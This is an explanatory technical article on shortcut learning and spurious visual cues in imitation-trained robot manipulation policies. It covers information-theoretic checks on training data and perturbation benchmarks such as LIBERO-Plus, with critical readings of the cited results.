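# Spurious visual cues and ignored instructions in robot manipulation policies trained by imitation

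## What these policies learn from demonstrations and what a shortcut is

A robot arm can learn a task by imitation. A person steers the arm through the task a few dozen times while a computer records the camera images and the movements, and a neural network learns to produce similar movements from similar images. The learned function from observations to movements is called a policy. Many recent policies also take a written instruction, so one network can do several tasks. Such a policy can pass every test that resembles its training and still depend on the wrong thing, such as the camera's position, a problem researchers call shortcut learning.

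Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, produced a clear case of a shortcut using a robot arm, two cameras, and a table holding a tissue bag, a snack bag and a plate. They recorded 20 demonstrations of moving the tissue bag to the plate, all from the left camera, and 20 of moving the snack bag, all from the right. Both bags were on the table every time. They used these 40 demonstrations to fine-tune $\pi_0$, a general-purpose policy pretrained on more than 10,000 hours of robot data (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024, *$\pi_0$*). When they gave the policy the left camera's view and asked for the snack bag, it often put the tissue bag on the plate instead. In a closely similar set-up, human graders scored the policy 0.6 on a scale where 1 means that its behaviour follows the camera view every time.

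### Behavioral cloning

The usual way to train such a policy is behavioral cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning with the demonstrator's actions as labels. Write $o$ for an observation, $\ell$ for the instruction and $a$ for the action the person took at that moment. Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimize

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(o,\ell,a)\sim D}\big[\mathcal{L}(\pi_\theta(o,\ell),a)\big],$$

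where $D$ is the set of demonstrations and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the mismatch between the policy's action and the person's, for example as a squared distance. The method needs no reward signal and no trial and error on the robot, which explains much of its appeal.

The training loss compares only actions. The data record that the arm went left, but not that it did so because the cup was there. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) describes this as learning what the human does without learning why. Training also scores the policy on images produced by a person steering the robot well. When the policy controls the robot, each action changes the next image, so one wrong reach early in a trial can lead to views that no demonstration contains.

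### What goes in and what comes out

*VLA-Adapter* (2025) presents a small policy for simulated tasks with typical inputs: an image from a fixed camera, an image from a wrist camera, and the instruction, inserted into a stock question about what the robot should do. At each step, the policy outputs seven numbers for a Franka Panda, a common research arm. Six change the gripper's position and orientation, and one opens or closes it. Many policies also take proprioception, the robot's readings of its own joints and gripper. $\pi_0$ takes two or three images, the instruction and the joint angles, and predicts 50 future actions at once, called an action chunk. At its top rate of 50 actions per second, a chunk lasts one second.

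Any of these inputs can contain a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the demonstrated action in the training data but does not determine the right action. The camera angle and the tablecloth are spurious cues in the images. If the arm always started a little further left for one task, its starting joint angles would be a spurious cue too.

$\pi_0$ is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. A VLA starts from a vision-language model, a network already trained on large collections of images and text to relate the two. An image encoder turns each camera image into a series of vectors in the same space as the word vectors, and a transformer processes them together. Developers then add a way to output actions. Some VLAs produce actions the way a language model produces words, one token after another. Others attach a separate network, an action expert, which takes in the language model's internal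 vectors through attention and outputs actions as continuous values. $\pi_0$ adds an action expert with 300 million parameters, trained from scratch, to PaliGemma, an open vision-language model with 3 billion parameters.

The design assumes that the policy will inherit enough understanding of words and images to act on the instruction, as Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Listening Becomes Easier*. The loss above does not guarantee this. Even if a pretrained model can tell a snack bag from a tissue bag, the policy built on it may not use that ability.

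The action expert in $\pi_0$ works by flow matching, a relative of the diffusion methods behind image generators. Training blends a demonstrated chunk $A$ with random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size into $A^\tau=\tau A+(1-\tau)\epsilon$, where $\tau$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the demonstrated chunk). The network receives the blend along with the images, the instruction and the joint angles, and learns to output the direction from the noise to the action, $A-\epsilon$, under a squared-error loss. (Black and colleagues print this difference with the opposite sign, which is inconsistent with their sampling rule.) On the robot, the expert starts from fresh noise and takes ten steps of size 0.1 along the predicted direction. This lets the policy represent several good motions. If demonstrators sometimes passed a mug on the left and sometimes on the right, the policy can produce either motion,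 whereas a policy that averaged them would hit the mug. Flow matching does not prevent shortcuts, because the training target is still whatever the demonstrator did.

### A definition of the shortcut

Gerigk and colleagues define a shortcut using four variables. Let $T$ be the task that the instruction specifies, $U$ the visual information needed to carry it out, $Z$ a visual cue irrelevant to the task, and $A$ the desired action. The camera images contain both $U$ and $Z$. The intended policy is $\pi_{\text{intended}}(A\mid U,T)$. The shortcut policy is $\pi_{\text{shortcut}}(A\mid U,Z)$, which uses the cue instead of the instruction. In the example of the two bags, $T$ is which bag to move, $U$ is where the bags and the plate are, and $Z$ is which camera took the picture. Shortcuts can arise when $T$ and $Z$ are statistically dependent in the training data, written $I_{\text{train}}(T;Z)>0$,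 which in this example means that knowing the camera helps predict which bag to move.

Xing and colleagues define a shortcut more broadly, as reliance on any factor that does not causally influence the right action. This definition also covers policies that take no instruction and rely on a cue instead of the relevant object.

Why does training not weed the shortcut out? Suppose that each task always comes with its own cue and that no two tasks share one. Then some function $g$ recovers the task from the cue, $T=g(Z)$, in every demonstration. Take any intended policy and build a shortcut policy from it:

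$$\pi_{\text{shortcut}}(A\mid U,Z)=\pi_{\text{intended}}(A\mid U,g(Z)).$$

On every training example $g(Z)$ equals $T$, so the two policies give the same output and have the same loss, whatever $\mathcal{L}$ is. More demonstrations of the same kind cannot distinguish them, and neither can a validation set held out from the same recording sessions. The policies differ only on pairings absent from training, such as the left camera with the snack-bag instruction, where $g$ returns "tissue bag". A test made of such pairings is called a crossed test.

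If the correlation is imperfect, the shortcut policy fits the demonstrations less well than the intended policy, but perhaps not by much. Had 2 of the 20 snack-bag demonstrations come from the left camera, training would penalize the shortcut policy on only those two. When both policies fit equally well, something other than the data determines which one the network learns. Gerigk and colleagues fine-tuned several VLAs on the same pair of tasks and found that how often the shortcut appeared varied greatly with the underlying vision-language model.

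Dai and colleagues make the same argument in linear algebra, using a robot that learns to grasp a cup that always stands next to a bowl. Each row of a matrix $M$ holds the inputs from one training moment, and the true weights $W^*$ produce the demonstrated actions $MW^*$. If the cup and the bowl always move together, the columns of $M$ are linearly dependent, so there are nonzero matrices $V$ with $MV=0$. For every such $V$, the weights $W^*+V$ also fit the demonstrations exactly.

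Suppose the bowl always stands 10 cm to the right of the cup in training. The rules "go to the cup", "go 10 cm left of the bowl" and "go to the average of those two points" then all send the arm to the same place. If the bowl is moved 20 cm further to the right, the cup rule still works, the bowl rule misses by 20 cm, and the averaging rule misses by 10 cm. So a policy can rely on a cue partially. Xing and colleagues allowed for this by scoring a trial 0.5 when the arm headed for a spot between the two objects.

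### The term "causal confusion"

Much of the literature calls this problem causal confusion. The term comes from de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, though the text of that paper mostly says "causal misidentification". In their illustration, a car's dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on images that include the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on and drives badly, while an identical network with the dashboard masked out drives well, though both fit the demonstrations. The same thing happened in standard control tasks when de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the observation. In the video game Pong, the policy given the previous action had a lower loss on held-out demonstrations but scored lower in actual play. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*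 (2020) credits them with identifying the phenomenon and calls the previous-action case the "copycat problem". By the time of Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, the term had a settled meaning: the policy attends to features that correlate with the expert's actions without influencing them, so it has a low loss on recorded data but performs poorly once it is in control. The brake light is an effect of the driver's own earlier action and would be there however carefully one collected the data, whereas the link between the left camera and the tissue bag is an accident of the recording schedule.

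### Three failures that look alike in a success rate

Most papers report a success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes the instructed task. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) defines success as a function of the scene's state and the instruction, which returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Trials that score 0 can fail in quite different ways.

The policy may fail because its input is unfamiliar. For example, if someone has turned the camera, the arm may drift or close on empty air without performing any task.

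The policy may also competently perform the wrong task, which is the failure that the definition of a shortcut describes. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) describes VLAs that, when given a new but feasible request in a familiar scene, fall back on the behavior they learned there.

Sometimes the gripper goes to the right object but the motion fails, for example when the grasp slips or the bowl lands beside the plate. In these cases, the policy has used the instruction but lacks the skill.

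*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an experiment that kept a simulated scene unchanged but replaced the instruction with one for another task possible in that scene. It then checked the goal conditions of every task to see which one the policy had completed. On one group of tasks, the policy completed the instructed task in 28% of trials, the scene's usual task in 30%, and neither in 42%. A success rate would report only the 28% and hide how often the policy did the usual task instead. Checking completed goals still doesn't explain the 42%, because it cannot distinguish an arm that moved aimlessly from one that reached for the right object but failed to grasp it.

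Separating those requires looking at where the gripper went. Xing and colleagues had people watch videos of every trial and score it 0, meaning no shortcut, whenever the policy tried to follow the instruction, even if it failed. Gerigk and colleagues automated the judgment for a task with two possible bowl positions by counting a trial as a shortcut if the gripper is nearer the wrong position when it first closes. One can then compute a shortcut rate, the share of crossed trials in which the policy attempts the task the cue suggests. A grounding rate is the share of trials in which the gripper touches the instructed object, whether or not the policy finishes the task.

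These measures can change independently. When Xing and colleagues made their training data more varied, the policies stopped relying on the camera viewpoint before they began to succeed at the instructed task. Success rates were still zero at that point, so anyone looking only at them would have concluded that the new data had no effect.

### The LIBERO suites

Much of the evidence on shortcuts in VLAs comes from *LIBERO*, a simulated benchmark that Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built to study robots that learn tasks one after another. It has 130 tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. A trial succeeds when every condition in the task's goal holds, for example that the drawer is open and the bowl is in it. Work on VLAs normally uses 40 of the tasks, in four suites that *DIVA* (2026) lists as Spatial, Object, Goal and Long (also called LIBERO-10). *VLA-Adapter* runs each task 50 times, for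 500 trials per suite.

Shortcuts depend on whether the scene alone identifies the task. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) determines this from the benchmark's specification files. The table combines its findings with lightly reworded sample instructions from *VLA-Trace* (2026).

| Suite | Sample instruction | How the ten tasks differ | Does the scene reveal the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
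| Spatial | Put the bowl in the top drawer on the plate | Same goal, different starting arrangement of two identical bowls | Yes, through the arrangement |
| Object | Put the ketchup in the basket | A different object to pick up, in its own scene | Yes |
| Goal | Put the bowl on the cabinet | Different goals in one shared scene | No |
| Long | Turn on the stove and put the moka pot on it | Longer jobs, spread over nine scenes | Yes, for eight of the ten |

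In Goal, all ten tasks share one scene with the same objects in the same places, so only the instruction can determine the task. Descriptions of Spatial differ. Liu and colleagues designed it around spatial relations, and *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* notes that the instruction specifies which of two identical bowls to take. But each task has its own starting arrangement, so a policy can learn which bowl to take from the arrangement alone, and *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* calls the instruction redundant there for this reason. *LangForce* (2026) likewise treats Spatial, Object and Long as suites in which each scene has a single task. This is nearly right for Long, where the exception is a living-room scene that has two tasks, which differ in which pair of groceries goes into the basket.

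By this count, the opening image is enough to identify the task in 28 of the 40 cases, so a policy that never used the instruction could in principle get a perfect score on those 28. In Goal, which has ten tasks, a policy that always carried out the same task would succeed in one trial out of ten.

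## Checking whether the training data give the task away

Before running a robot, one can check whether the images in any set of demonstrations reveal the task. Counting the LIBERO tasks that can be identified from the opening image is a rough version of this check. The exact version uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. A variable that takes its values with probabilities $p_i$ has entropy $H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$ bits, or $\log_2 n$ bits if its $n$ values are equally likely. The conditional entropy $H(\ell\mid o)$ is the average uncertainty about the instruction $\ell$ that remains after seeing the image $o$.

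### The most that an instruction can add

Watching what the robot does next may reduce that remaining uncertainty. The size of the reduction is the conditional mutual information between instruction and action:

$$I(\ell;a\mid o)=H(\ell\mid o)-H(\ell\mid a,o)\;\le\;H(\ell\mid o).$$

The inequality holds because the entropy of a discrete variable, such as an instruction, is never negative. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also measures how much the instruction reveals about the action once the image is known. *LangForce* uses the term "information collapse" for datasets in which this quantity is nearly zero.

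If every demonstration in a scene shows the same task, $H(\ell\mid o)$ is 0 bits and the instruction adds no information. If the scene has ten equally likely tasks, the instruction can add at most $\log_2 10\approx 3.3$ bits. Uneven proportions lower this limit. If one of the ten tasks makes up 91% of the demonstrations and the others 1% each, the limit is only about 0.7 bits.

$H(\ell\mid o)$ limits how much a policy can lower its training loss by using the instruction. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) points out that under a log-likelihood loss, the best possible policy reaches a loss of $H(a\mid o,\ell)$. Without the instruction, the best possible loss is $H(a\mid o)$. The difference is $I(\ell;a\mid o)$, which is at most $H(\ell\mid o)$.

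*LangForce* goes further and claims that zero information prevents the model from learning any dependence on the instruction beyond what the image already captures. This doesn't follow, because with zero information a policy that uses the instruction and one that ignores it can fit the data equally well. Gerigk and colleagues found that which one the network learns depends partly on the underlying vision-language model.

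*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* states that in most VLA datasets the image nearly determines the instruction. It gives the example of a visible drawer, which suggests an instruction to open or close it. Taken literally, this example leaves up to 1 bit of uncertainty about the instruction, unless the image also shows whether the drawer is already open.

The inequality gives only a ceiling. *CAST* (2025) supplies a floor, using a short label $m$ for the robot's next movement, such as "move left":

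$$I(\ell;a\mid o)\;\ge\;H(m\mid o)-H(m\mid \ell,o).$$

The floor is high when the next movement is hard to guess from the image alone but easy to guess from the image and the instruction together. If a scene has two equally common tasks, one starting with a move to the left and the other with a move to the right, the ceiling and the floor are both 1 bit at the start, so the instruction adds exactly 1 bit. A second later the arm is visibly moving to one side, and the image alone shows which task it is. So even in an ambiguous scene, the policy doesn't need the instruction for much of the training data.

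### Counting and estimating the uncertainty

In a benchmark with labeled tasks, one can simply count. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, define scene entropy as the uncertainty about the task given the scene's initial specification. They count tasks rather than sentences, so different wordings of one request share a label. This matters because ten wordings of the same request would raise $H(\ell\mid o)$ to 3.3 bits without making the action any less predictable. If each task has the same number of demonstrations, scene $s$ offers $K_s$ tasks and there are $K$ tasks in all, then

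$$H_{\text{scene}}=\sum_s \frac{K_s}{K}\log_2 K_s.$$

Guo and colleagues obtain 0.880 bits for the four LIBERO suites. Goal contributes $\tfrac{10}{40}\times 3.32=0.83$ of this, the shared living-room scene in Long contributes $\tfrac{2}{40}\times 1=0.05$, and the other 28 tasks contribute nothing. The average doesn't show this split, so it helps to look at each scene separately. Guo and colleagues' own benchmark reaches 3.782 bits, with 75 tasks in six scene configurations, four with 16 tasks, one with seven and one with four.

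In one of those scenes, with 16 tasks involving objects of different colors, sizes and shapes, the policy $\pi_{0.5}$ (a successor to $\pi_0$) completed 100% of the tasks it had trained on, but 9.4% when the instruction was left empty. High scene entropy thus rules out the scene shortcut, in which a policy does the scene's usual task whatever the instruction, but not the instruction shortcut, in which a policy goes to where the named object stood in training. In a scene that tests spatial relations, $\pi_0$ scored 98.2% for choosing the right target in familiar layouts and 0.0% after Guo and colleagues swapped the objects' positions.

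Large collections of real demonstrations come with free-form instructions and no list of scenes, so the entropy has to be estimated. One way is to train a classifier to predict the task from the image and measure its cross-entropy on held-out episodes. Li, Jangir and colleagues (2026) apply this method to verbs in *Lost in Reconstruction*, using 27,271 real-robot episodes from BridgeData V2 whose instructions contain 17 different verbs. They subtract the classifier's held-out cross-entropy from the entropy of the verbs to estimate how much information the inputs carry about the verb. Their classifiers receive the first and last frames, the arm's trajectory, or both, and the trajectory adds an estimated 0.059 bits to what the two frames reveal. These figures do not measure how much the opening image reveals, because the last frame shows the outcome. A classifier that receives only the first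 frame would measure this.

Apart from sampling error, the classifier's cross-entropy can overestimate the true conditional entropy but cannot underestimate it. A low value is therefore good evidence that the images reveal the task, but a high value may only mean that the classifier is poor.

A measurement in *LangForce* shows the difficulty. The paper estimates $H(\ell\mid o)$ on LIBERO-Goal using a proxy, the loss of a fine-tuned VLA when it predicts the words of the instruction from the image, over 40,000 samples. This loss is 8.51 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). But LIBERO-Goal's ten tasks, if equally likely, have an entropy of only $\ln 10\approx 2.3$ nats for the whole instruction, so most of the loss must come from the model's poor word prediction. *LangForce* interprets its own method's higher value, 9.47, as a sign that the model preserves the scene's ambiguity, but worse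 word prediction would explain it equally well.

### Datasets pooled from separate collections

The largest robot datasets pool demonstrations that different laboratories recorded separately, each with its own cameras, tables and tasks. Xing and colleagues model how such pooling creates spurious cues. Let $u$ be a factor that matters for the task, such as the instruction, and $z$ one that does not, such as the viewpoint. They measure the link between them by normalized mutual information,

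$$\bar I(u,z)=\frac{2\,I(u,z)}{H(u)+H(z)},$$

which is 0 when the factors are independent and 1 when each determines the other. The model assumes that $u$ and $z$ are independent inside each sub-dataset and that all sub-datasets contribute equally. The results below are for two sub-datasets.

Suppose the two have no task and no viewpoint in common. The viewpoint then reveals which sub-dataset a demonstration came from, which is worth 1 bit, and independence within each sub-dataset means that it reveals nothing more about the task. So $I(u,z)=1$. The entropy of each factor is its average within the two sub-datasets plus 1 bit for the choice between them, for example $H(u)=\tfrac12[H(u_1)+H(u_2)]+1$. Putting these into the definition gives

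$$\bar I(u,z)=\frac{4}{C+4},\qquad C=H(u_1)+H(u_2)+H(z_1)+H(z_2).$$

The experiment with the two bags has one task and one camera in each half, so $C=0$ and the value is 1. If each laboratory instead records four tasks from four viewpoints, all equally often, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, so $C=8$ and the value falls to 1/3. The viewpoint still gives 1 bit of information about the task, because it narrows the eight tasks to four. But specifying a task now takes 3 bits, so a policy relying only on the viewpoint would have to guess among those four. Diversity within the sub-datasets therefore weakens the shortcut, although viewpoint and task remain correlated.

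Overlap between the sub-datasets reduces the correlation itself. For each factor and each sub-dataset, take the share of demonstrations whose value also occurs in the other sub-dataset, and add up the four shares to get $C_{\text{int}}$, which runs from 0 to 4. Xing and colleagues give the bound

$$\bar I(u,z)\le\frac{4-C_{\text{int}}}{C+4-C_{\text{int}}}.$$

With $C=8$ and half of the demonstrations shared on every count, $C_{\text{int}}=2$ and the bound is 0.2. However, the proof assumes that both sub-datasets use each shared value equally often, a condition the proposition omits. Suppose one laboratory records the tissue bag in 99% of its demonstrations and uses the left camera in 99%, while the other does each in 1%. Both bags and both cameras occur in both sub-datasets, so $C_{\text{int}}=4$ and the stated bound is 0, but the actual value is 0.86. A dataset check should therefore compare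 how often each pairing occurs, since even a few stray examples of a pairing count as overlap.

The assumption of independence within a sub-dataset can also fail. Xing and colleagues found sub-datasets that violate it. In one from Berkeley, people's activity changed the background over the same periods in which the task changed. Such a sub-dataset contains a shortcut even before it is pooled with others.

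### What Open X-Embodiment looks like

Xing and colleagues examined 27 sub-datasets of Open X-Embodiment, a pooled collection of more than one million robot episodes that many general-purpose policies use for pretraining. They converted each episode's first image into a feature vector with two pretrained image encoders, and its instruction into another with a text encoder. The diversity of a sub-dataset is then

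$$S=\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-t\lVert x-y\rVert^2}\big]},$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the vectors of two randomly chosen episodes and $t$ sets how close two vectors must be to count as similar. Every sub-dataset had much lower visual and textual diversity than common collections of web images and captions. Even DROID, whose creators set out to make it diverse, fell short by several orders of magnitude.

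The sub-datasets also hardly overlap. Of 182,158 tasks, 165 occur in more than one sub-dataset, and only 13 of the 351 pairs of sub-datasets (3.70%) share a task. Most sub-datasets have fewer than ten distinct instructions. In a plot of the visual features, the sub-datasets form separate clusters, whereas the web collections mix. A similarity measure shows that scenes are broadly alike across sub-datasets, since most show an indoor tabletop, but that close matches are rare. The model predicts strong spurious cues under these conditions.

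The measurements do not quantify those cues. The diversity index is not an entropy, so it cannot stand in for $C$ in $4/(C+4)$, and Xing and colleagues do not compute $C$ for any real dataset. Web photographs are also a demanding standard for tabletop robots. Low visual diversity is not always a fault, because the important question is whether the images vary independently of the task. LIBERO-Goal is visually monotonous, yet every task in it requires the instruction.

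In Open X-Embodiment, the sub-datasets lie further apart in their images than in their instructions, which may explain why policies favor visual cues over words when both predict the action. For a linear model that starts from zero weights, Xing and colleagues show that the first training step on each factor is proportional to that factor's covariance with the action. Moving the sub-datasets $t$ times further apart in one factor makes that step roughly $t$ times larger, so the model learns the more widely separated factor first. They offer this as a hypothesis for real policies, which are not linear and usually don't start from zero weights.

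### Training a policy without the instruction

The most direct check is to remove the instructions from the training data, train the policy as usual, and measure how well it does. This takes more computing but no theory. The policy's score is limited by what the images reveal about the task and by how the test is set up. Removing the instructions only at test time is a different check, because it tests a policy that could have learned to use them.

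*LangForce* reports three such experiments, all with a VLA built on the 4-billion-parameter vision-language model Qwen3-VL. The first used 24 tabletop tasks for a humanoid robot from RoboCasa, a simulated household benchmark. The blind policy completed 44.6% of trials, and the same kind of policy with instructions completed 47.8%. If each was tested on 50 trials per task, the gap is about one and a half standard errors and could be due to chance.

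The difference is larger in some groups of tasks than it is on average. On four tasks that involve moving an object off a plate, the blind policy averaged 42.0%, compared with 58.5% for the policy given instructions. On six tasks that end with closing a cabinet, drawer or microwave, the blind policy did slightly better, at 54.0% compared with 50.3%. The instruction may well matter for some of these tasks, so the two policies should be compared task by task.

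For the second experiment, *LangForce* trained one policy on all four LIBERO suites and tested it 500 times on each. The last column below follows from the number of distinct scenes in each suite.

| Suite | Trained without instruction | Trained with instruction | Highest possible score without instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% | 100% |
| Object | 99.6% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Long | 86.0% | 92.0% | 90% |
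| Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% | 10% |
| Average | 71.4% | 96.5% | 75% |

A blind policy's choice of task cannot depend on the request, so if it completes at most one task per trial, it can score no more than about 10% on Goal, whether it always does the same task or picks one at random. The score of 9.8% is close to that limit, which suggests that the blind policy had learned the movements well and completed some task in nearly every trial. The limit on Long is 90% because only two of its tasks share a scene, and a blind policy can do only one of them at a time.

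A policy that never received an instruction scored 71.4% on a benchmark meant for language-conditioned robots, and on Object it did as well as the policy that had instructions. A high score on Spatial, Object or Long is therefore weak evidence that a policy follows instructions, though it is also no evidence that the policy ignores them. The policy trained with instructions must have used them on Goal, where it reached 97.4%. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* finds the same ordering of suites with a different VLA trained on all four. When its instructions became unreadable at test time, that VLA scored 10% on Goal, 82 to 86% on Spatial and 100% on Object.

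### A loss of 0.13 against 0.08

The third experiment in *LangForce* uses real demonstrations from two large collections, BridgeData V2 and Fractal. The policy without instructions reached a training loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the policy with instructions. *LangForce* calls these losses comparable and concludes that the model can find visual shortcuts even in varied, real-world data.

The gap may not be small. With the instruction, the loss falls from the blind policy's 0.13 to 0.08, a reduction of about 38%. Some of the remaining 0.08 presumably comes from variation between human demonstrators that no policy could predict, so the instruction would account for an even larger share of the avoidable error. The loss is also averaged over whole episodes, including the many moments when the arm's position already reveals the task. If the instruction mattered only in the first fifth of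 each episode, an average gap of 0.05 would mean a gap of 0.25 there. And since these are training losses, the blind policy may have reached 0.13 partly by memorizing individual episodes.

*LangForce* treats the losses as only a preliminary sign and bases its argument on tests in SimplerEnv, a simulator with scenes modeled on the same real-robot set-ups. There the blind policy succeeded in almost no trials, while the corresponding policy with instructions averaged 55.2% over four tasks. This shows that a low training loss does not guarantee a working policy. It is poor evidence that ordinary training on these data produces policies that ignore the instruction, because such a policy should have failed as the blind one did, whereas the policy with instructions often succeeded. The near-zero success rate also does not show why the blind policy failed. It may have carried out other tasks competently,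 or the unfamiliar simulated images may have left it unable to do any task. Comparing both policies' losses on the opening moments of held-out episodes, before the arm's movement gives the task away, would be more informative.

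## Testing with changed cameras, backgrounds and distractor objects

Checks on the data show which shortcuts are possible, but one has to run a trained policy to learn what it does. The simplest test is to change something that should not affect the task, such as the color of the wall, and count how often the policy still succeeds. This kind of perturbation test requires no access to the training data or the network's internals.

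### Running the test

The tester keeps the task, the instruction and the success condition fixed and changes one factor at a time. The task must still be possible in the changed scene. If the instruction asks for the bowl next to the cookie box, the tester can move the bowl only to places where that description stays true.

Each perturbed score should be compared with the same policy's unperturbed score. OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter VLA, succeeds in 76.5% of ordinary LIBERO trials, while OpenVLA-OFT, a version with a revised fine-tuning method, succeeds in 97.1%. If both scored 70% with a new tablecloth, OpenVLA would have dropped by 6.5 percentage points and OpenVLA-OFT by 27.1.

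The size of the change matters too, because turning a camera by 2 degrees and moving it 75 degrees around the table are very different tests. Testing several sizes shows how large a change must be before the policy begins to fail. This takes many trials, because at a true success rate of 70%, the standard error is about 12 percentage points with 15 trials and about 1.2 with 1,500.

Early studies often used fewer than 100 hand-designed test scenes. *The Colosseum*, a 2024 benchmark by Pumacay and colleagues, generated its scenes automatically and varied the objects, background, lighting and camera separately. Later benchmarks varied more factors, in finer steps.

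### The LIBERO-Plus benchmark

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied seven kinds of change to the 40 standard LIBERO tasks. According to its supplement, the team generated 500 variants for each combination of task suite and kind of change, 14,000 in all. They then discarded variants that all or most of their baseline policies solved and balanced the rest, which left 10,030. The table gives success rates in percent.

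| Factor | What changes | Variants | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Distance (up to doubled), position around the scene (15–75°) or direction (2–10°) of the fixed camera | 1,599 | 0.8 | 56.4 | 10.4 |
| Robot start | The arm's initial joint angles | 1,550 | 3.5 | 31.9 | 38.7 |
| Language | Rewording of the same request | 1,537 | 23.0 | 79.5 | 70.5 |
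| Light | Color, direction, highlights, shadows | 1,142 | 8.1 | 88.7 | 76.8 |
| Background | Textures of walls, floor and table | 1,076 | 34.8 | 93.3 | 93.6 |
| Noise | Blur, fog or distortion in the image | 1,601 | 15.2 | 75.8 | 49.9 |
| Layout | Added objects, or a moved target | 1,525 | 28.5 | 74.2 | 69.9 |
| All variants | | 10,030 | 15.6 | 69.6 | 55.8 |

New textures barely affect OpenVLA-OFT, but it fails in almost half of the variants with a changed camera and two thirds of those with a new starting pose. OpenVLA almost never succeeds once the camera has moved. A later section discusses why the starting pose matters so much, which is a question about memorized trajectories.

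Because easy variants were discarded, these figures are not success rates under a random change of each kind. Discarding them had a modest effect on OpenVLA-OFT, which had previously scored 59.7% under camera changes and 92.4% under background changes.

Fei and colleagues also sort the variants into five difficulty levels based on whether four chosen policies solve them, from level 1, which all four solve, to level 5, which none does. The success of those four policies therefore declines from level 1 to level 5 by definition. The levels also don't measure how far anything moved. Plotting success against the angle or distance of the camera movement would show how much of it a policy tolerates.

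The average for reworded instructions doesn't show how much results differed between suites. OpenVLA-OFT scored 99.0% on Object, where the scene already identifies the task, and 53.2% on Goal, where only the instruction does.

The layout score also combines two changes, adding unfamiliar objects and moving the target. Fei and colleagues found that for several policies, including $\pi_0$, the added objects reduced success only slightly, whereas moving the target reduced it a lot. They conclude that these policies had memorized where objects stand. That is plausible, but a moved target also requires a different reach and grasp, so some of the loss may reflect a lack of skill.

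### What the wrist camera contributes

The variant of OpenVLA-OFT that scores 10.4% under camera changes has no wrist camera and uses only the fixed camera's view. This hardly matters in unchanged scenes, where it still scores 95.3%.

LIBERO-Plus moves only the fixed camera, so a policy with a wrist camera still receives one image with its usual geometry. This explains part of its advantage over policies that lack a wrist camera. When Fei and colleagues replaced the fixed camera's image with a black frame, three policies with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of trials. When both images were black, success rates fell nearly to zero.

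A tester should record which cameras each policy uses before comparing scores. Perturbing the wrist camera would also make sense on a real robot, because that camera can come loose or get dirty like any other.

### Two changes at once

A new room usually differs from the old one in more than one way. Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT with six factors (all but language) singly and in pairs, with 2,000 trials each. It succeeded in 85.75% of trials with a new background and 57.3% with a moved camera. Suppose that each change removes the same fraction of successes whether or not the other is present. With 97.1% as the unperturbed score, the pair should then give

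$$\frac{0.8575\times 0.573}{0.971}\approx 0.51.$$

The measured rate was 37.7%. Of the 15 pairs, 12 showed a statistically significant shortfall of this kind. Tests that change one factor at a time therefore overestimate how well a policy will handle several changes at once.

### Scores in 2026, with and without perturbed training data

A policy can do well on LIBERO-Plus by generalizing from the standard LIBERO demonstrations, or because its developers added training demonstrations with the same kinds of change as the test. Scores achieved in these two ways measure different things, so they belong in separate comparisons.

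Fei and colleagues replayed the recorded LIBERO actions in altered scenes and kept the runs that still succeeded, which gave them more than 20,000 new trajectories. The new data varied every factor except the robot's starting pose, though the object changes only added objects and did not move targets. Fine-tuning on this data raised the success rate of a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained jointly on all four suites from 67.9% to 79.5% overall, and from 55.6% to 92.8% under camera changes. The training cameras differed from the test cameras by only 5 degrees, so the camera result is weak evidence of how the policy would perform with a camera placed somewhere quite new.

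Newer policies reach similar or higher totals without such data. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboSeed*, trained a VLA called ABot-M0 on standard LIBERO alone and ran it once on each variant. It solved 8,027 of the 10,030, or 80.0%. *ΔWAM* (2026) presents a world action model, a policy that also learns to predict future video, fine-tuned on the official demonstrations. The paper also lists $\pi_{0.5}$ at 85.7%. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, give 84.6% for $\pi_{0.5}$, which they describe as a single policy trained on the 40 LIBERO tasks. "Standard" in the next table refers to fine-tuning, before which $\pi_{0.5}$ had already been trained on a large amount of other robot data.

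| Policy | LIBERO training data | Camera | Robot start | Layout | All variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, joint version | Standard | 55.6 | 21.7 | 68.7 | 67.9 |
| ABot-M0, trained by Ma and colleagues | Standard | 65.7 | 60.8 | 79.1 | 80.0 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, as listed in *ΔWAM* | Standard | 75.4 | 77.5 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| *ΔWAM* | Standard | 60.9 | 96.2 | 58.4 | 87.8 (reported) |
| OpenVLA-OFT, joint version | With perturbed data | 92.8 | 30.3 | 77.6 | 79.5 |

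The 87.8% for *ΔWAM* would be the highest total in the table, but it doesn't match the policy's factor scores. Their average, weighted by the number of variants, is 82.8%, which is below the total for $\pi_{0.5}$. The same calculation reproduces the total for $\pi_{0.5}$ to within 0.1 points. Unless one of the factor scores is wrong, $\pi_{0.5}$ remains ahead.

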